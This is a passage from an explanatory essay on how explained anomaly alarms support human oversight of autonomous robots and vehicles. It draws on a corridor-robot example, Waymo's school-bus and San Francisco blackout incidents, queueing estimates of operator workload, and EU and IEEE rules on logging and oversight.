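People can also trust a machine too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which judges ignored helpful bail recommendations, and other research in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI. Operators therefore need to be suspicious of the messages that are likely to be wrong, because making them more suspicious in general would lead them to ignore good advice.

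Showing the evidence for a second answer may also help. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI highlighted the words in a beer review that supported its judgement. When it also highlighted the words that supported the opposite judgement, people were less inclined to follow wrong advice, but they did slightly worse overall than with the one-sided version. The researchers also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. This may have shifted reliance in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. For the corridor robot, a two-sided message would give the evidence for slipping wheels next to the evidence for dirt.

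*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists other measures that have worked in experiments. One is a cognitive forcing function, which makes people think for themselves before they accept the machine's answer. For instance, an operator might have to look at the camera image and choose a likely cause before seeing the robot's diagnosis. This takes time, so it suits the decision to release a stopped robot better than the decision to stop it.

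Another is a short lesson on where the system goes wrong. In one experiment, such a lesson made people rely less on a model when its input was unlike its training data, which is also when an anomaly detector raises its alarms. A trainer could tape over part of the corridor robot's scanner window on one run and wet the floor on the next. The operator would see the laser speed fall below the wheel speeds both times, and would learn not to assume that a dirty scanner is the cause.

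## How explained alarms support human oversight

A moving robot has to make itself safe within seconds, before an operator has time to weigh an explanation such as dirt or slipping wheels. The explanation helps afterwards, when the operator decides what the robot should do next, when one person handles alarms from several robots, and when investigators reconstruct an accident.

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

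Suppose the corridor robot drives at $v = 1$ m/s, takes $t = 0.3$ s to raise an alarm and start braking, and slows at $a = 1$ m/s². It comes to rest after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 \text{ m}$$

If the robot waited ten seconds for an operator's reply, it would travel about ten metres before it began to brake. It should therefore brake on the alarm alone, whatever the cause. It could slow down first, which is less disruptive than stopping and, at 0.5 m/s, reduces the stopping distance to 0.28 m. An engineer could set a low threshold for slowing and a higher one for stopping, so that many false alarms would each delay the robot by only a few seconds.

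Once the robot has stopped, the operator has four main choices.

| Decision | When it is right | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | The cause is harmless or gone | Somebody moved a shelf, and the map now shows it |
| Take over | The robot chooses badly, but its sensors and motors work | It can't find a way round a parked trolley |
| Reroute | The cause stays in one place | The floor is wet |
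| Repair | The cause travels with the robot | The wheels are worn or the scanner is dirty |

A message that distinguishes between the last two cases is useful even if the faulty part is unknown. The evidence is easy to get with several robots. If a second robot records normal speeds on the same stretch a minute later, the first one probably has worn wheels or a dirty scanner.

Taking over from an autonomous system also carries risks. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of autonomous ships that people supervise from the shore. In the procedure it describes, the ship first tries to recover on its own within a set time, and the operator accepts or overrides any solution the ship proposes. The operator can err by taking over needlessly, at the wrong moment or not at all. One analysis in the review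 found about 51% more scenarios for unsafe decisions when the operator was controlling the ship than when only supervising it.

Experience affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could help once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to, and the researchers simulated the result. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. The novices' help did not significantly increase the area the robot explored, but help from the other two groups did. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

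The novices were about as confident as the experienced participants, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, though only 19 people gave a rating. The statistics appear to treat each person's four interventions as independent, so the differences between groups are less certain than they look. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help. A message such as "Stuck for 10 seconds, still trying to reverse" might keep a novice from stepping in too soon, though the study did not test explanations.

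### A correct stop and a wrong release

In January 2026, a driverless car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car belonged to Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose remote agents answer questions from its cars. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. It did not hit anyone.

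The car was right to stop, and it asked about the fact that mattered. The mistake came when it was released from the stop. Waymo had stated that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this car followed one that was wrong.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't tell the agent how sure the car is. The message "Probably a school bus with its stop arms out. Is it safe to pass?" would have given the agent a reason to look again. The car could ask a second agent whenever the first agent's answer contradicts the car's own estimate and would set it moving. This takes time, but a car already stopped behind a stop arm can wait longer.

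### How many robots one person can supervise

Suppose each corridor robot makes four patrols an hour and raises a false alarm on 5% of them, which is 0.2 false alarms an hour. Real anomalies add 0.05, so the alarm rate $\lambda$ is 0.25 an hour. If an alarm takes the operator $\tau = 6$ minutes on average, and alarms may fill half of each hour, the operator can supervise about

$$N = \frac{30}{\lambda \tau} = \frac{30}{0.25 \times 6} = 20 \text{ robots}$$

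The other half of the hour provides slack for alarms, which arrive irregularly and would otherwise queue up. The next table uses a standard queueing model in which alarms and handling times vary at random and a stopped robot raises no further alarms.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator starts on an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 48% | 5 minutes |
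| 30 | 70% | 11 minutes |
| 40 | 88% | 26 minutes |

Doubling the number of robots from 20 to 40 makes the wait more than five times as long.

Suppose a correct label naming the cause cuts the time per alarm to 3 minutes, while a wrong one raises it to 9 because the operator spends 3 minutes on the wrong lead before starting again. Labels then save time overall if more than half are correct. But the crane decoder's 88% accuracy with cameras applies only to runs in which a motor was slow. In this example, four out of five alarms are false, and a decoder that always names a part mislabels every false alarm.

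| Alarm | Average time per alarm | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.0 minutes | 20 |
| Label right for 88% of all alarms | 3.7 minutes | 32 |
| Label right for 88% of real anomalies and no false alarms | 7.9 minutes | 15 |
| No label, half as many false alarms | 6.0 minutes | 33 |

The decoder needs to be able to output "no fault found", or it will waste more time than it saves. Halving the false alarms saves about as much time as a good label, although raising the threshold also means missing more anomalies. Any wrong label could also lead the operator to release a defective robot. With 32 robots and the good label, an eight-hour shift brings 64 alarms and about eight wrong labels.

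In the "six-ships concept" for remote shipping that Zhang and colleagues describe, one operator could supervise up to six vessels in open sea with little traffic, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. Six ships would fill the whole hour, so if one needs an extra 20 minutes, two others go uninspected. The review adds that operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively with current interfaces, so the limit may be well below six.

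Waymo's agents, by contrast, only respond to requests from the cars and don't monitor them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. All seven companies that the senator's office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose this.

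### When every robot asks at once

The queueing model assumes that alarms are independent. If a cleaning crew washes all the plant's floors and all 20 robots raise an alarm at once, the operator reaches the last alarm after 114 minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

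A later filing to California's utilities regulator supports this account (Waymo, 2026). Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. The filing doesn't include the number of requests or the time agents took to answer, so nobody outside the company can calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

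The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since only 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the area during those hours. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. Still, SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Officials said at a city hearing that dispatchers had called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

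Each car could already report that a traffic signal was dark, but the company had no quick way to recognise that hundreds of requests had the same cause. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in such requests, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often.

Explained alarms help an operator see which alarms probably share a cause. If twenty alarms from freshly washed floors all read "laser speed below both wheel speeds", the operator can treat them as one problem instead of twenty and slow the whole fleet with a single decision. The operator could overlook a robot with worn wheels in such a group, so the monitor should check each robot again once it reaches a dry floor.

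The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require releasing particular cars first. He adds that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow faster than the shortage of agents alone would. A message that includes the robot's position and what it is blocking would help set the order.

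### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose the corridor robot raises an alarm, the operator accepts the message "moved shelf", and the robot drives on and hits a trolley. Investigators might consider three explanations for the collision, and they would expect a different record for each.

| Logged quantity | Dirt hid the trolley | The controller ignored the trolley | The trolley rolled out too late |
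|---|---|---|---|
| Laser distances ahead | Never match the trolley | Shrink steadily | Drop suddenly just before impact |
| Model's trust in the scanner | Probably falling | Normal | Normal until the drop |
| Motor command | Drive on | Drive on | Brake at once |

The log should include the raw readings as well as the internal variables, because the model's trust in the scanner could also have fallen when somebody moved the shelf. It should also record the software version and the threshold. If engineers have updated the model since the accident, running the old readings through the new version may give a different score and a different list of responsible variables. Investigators also need the message the operator saw and the operator's answer to tell whether the operator made a bad decision or responded reasonably to a bad message.

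The NTSB report on the school bus incident uses video and quotes the car's question and the agent's reply. It establishes that a wrong answer preceded the illegal pass, but doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of about 0.15 seconds for its American centres, much less than the time between the car's stop and the reply, during which four other vehicles passed the bus. The agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. The investigation is still open, and the picture on the agent's screen and the car's own estimate that the signals were active would help show which explanation is right.

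Counting incidents also takes judgement. California defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. The state's regulator, CPUC, noted that companies previously did not have to submit detailed information about such stops. Waymo objects that without an expert review of each stop, it isn't always possible to be certain the help was necessary. A log that recorded why the car was waiting would make that review easier.

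### What the rules require

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to alarms. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

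A 2026 amending law postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws. It is less clear whether the two articles will bind robots directly. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the provisional deal of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the adopted text, also treats machinery as a special case, so a robot builder should start with the Machinery Regulation.

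That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The information must give an accurate view of the machine's operation and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not run unless the supervisory function is active. The regulation also has rules on logging, including a record of safety software versions.

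IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard approved in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the low levels require documentation and training material. Higher levels require a system that can explain on request what it has just done and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

None of these texts prescribes an attribution method, and a ranked list of variables meets only a small part of each.

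| Rule | What attribution can add | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A list of variables to store with each alarm | Automatic event records with times |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Help in interpreting an alarm | A safe stop, training, and the authority to override |
| Machinery Regulation | The readings behind a warning | A view of the machine and its surroundings, and remote controls |
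| IEEE 7001 | Part of the answer to "Why did you stop?" | Documentation, and answers to "What would you do if…?" |

A company could satisfy much of this on paper and still leave its operators badly placed to oversee its robots. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people who supervise partly automated cars bear legal and moral responsibility without the stable information, training and control they need. More detail doesn't always help, and they cite research in which very specific explanations revealed the car's errors and made people more anxious without making them feel safer. An explanation can also shift blame onto the operator if the company later points to a warning in the log that the operator had only four seconds to read.

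### What a safety case needs from the model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a safety case needs more than accurate prediction. World models learn which events usually follow others, but they don't typically represent the assumptions, limits and causal links that a safety claim depends on. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility but be unable to infer how safety changes when visibility gets worse during a journey.

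The corridor robot's safety case claims that it will stop before it reaches a person who steps out 1.2 m ahead. On a dry floor it needs 0.8 m, so the claim holds. If a wet floor cuts its braking to 0.4 m/s², it needs $0.3 + 1.25 = 1.55$ m, and the claim fails even though the scanner, the detector and the brakes all work. At 0.5 m/s it would need only 0.46 m on the wet floor, so slowing down makes the claim true again. The model can reach that conclusion only if it connects grip with braking distance, and braking distance with speed. An alarm that lists "laser speed" as the top variable doesn't make that connection, but one that reports a possible loss of grip shows the robot which assumption of the safety case may no longer hold.

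The case also needs evidence that the alarm goes off when it should. If engineers tape over part of the scanner window in 100 independent trials and the detector raises an alarm every time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### When stopping is the hazard

A simpler design would leave out the explanation. If the alarm is reliable and the robot stops safely, a technician can inspect the robot after every alarm, and no explanation can mislead anyone. This is a good design for a slow robot in a quiet corridor with a technician nearby. It is also easier to test than any explanation method.

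The design depends on the stop being safe. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. on the day of the San Francisco outage, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

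Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a state in which a vehicle can safely wait, typically at the side of the road. Smith wants the industry's definition to exclude pausing in a live traffic lane. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars pull over when the connection to the remote agents fails or becomes too slow. This assumes that the car can reach the roadside without remote help.

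For some machines, no single fallback is safe for every fault. A boat that cuts its engine drifts with the current, and a quadcopter that stops its motors falls. A quadcopter with a weak motor should probably land at once, but one that has lost its position estimate may do better to hover until it has detected what is below. The right response depends on the cause, and the machine has to respond before a person could read a message, so the diagnosis is valuable even if no operator sees it.

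The outage gives only limited support for addressing explanations to people. The cars' requests already included the reason for waiting, but the jams still happened. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for rules guaranteeing backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. More staff would have shortened the queue, as would letting the cars cross dark junctions without asking.

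Even after a safe stop, somebody has to decide when the robot may move again, and the remote agent in the school bus incident got that decision wrong. A technician's inspection can replace the alarm's explanation only if the robot can safely stay where it is until the inspection is done. An engineer can check this by considering what would happen if the robot stood for an hour at the worst point on its route, which for the corridor robot might be in front of a fire exit.
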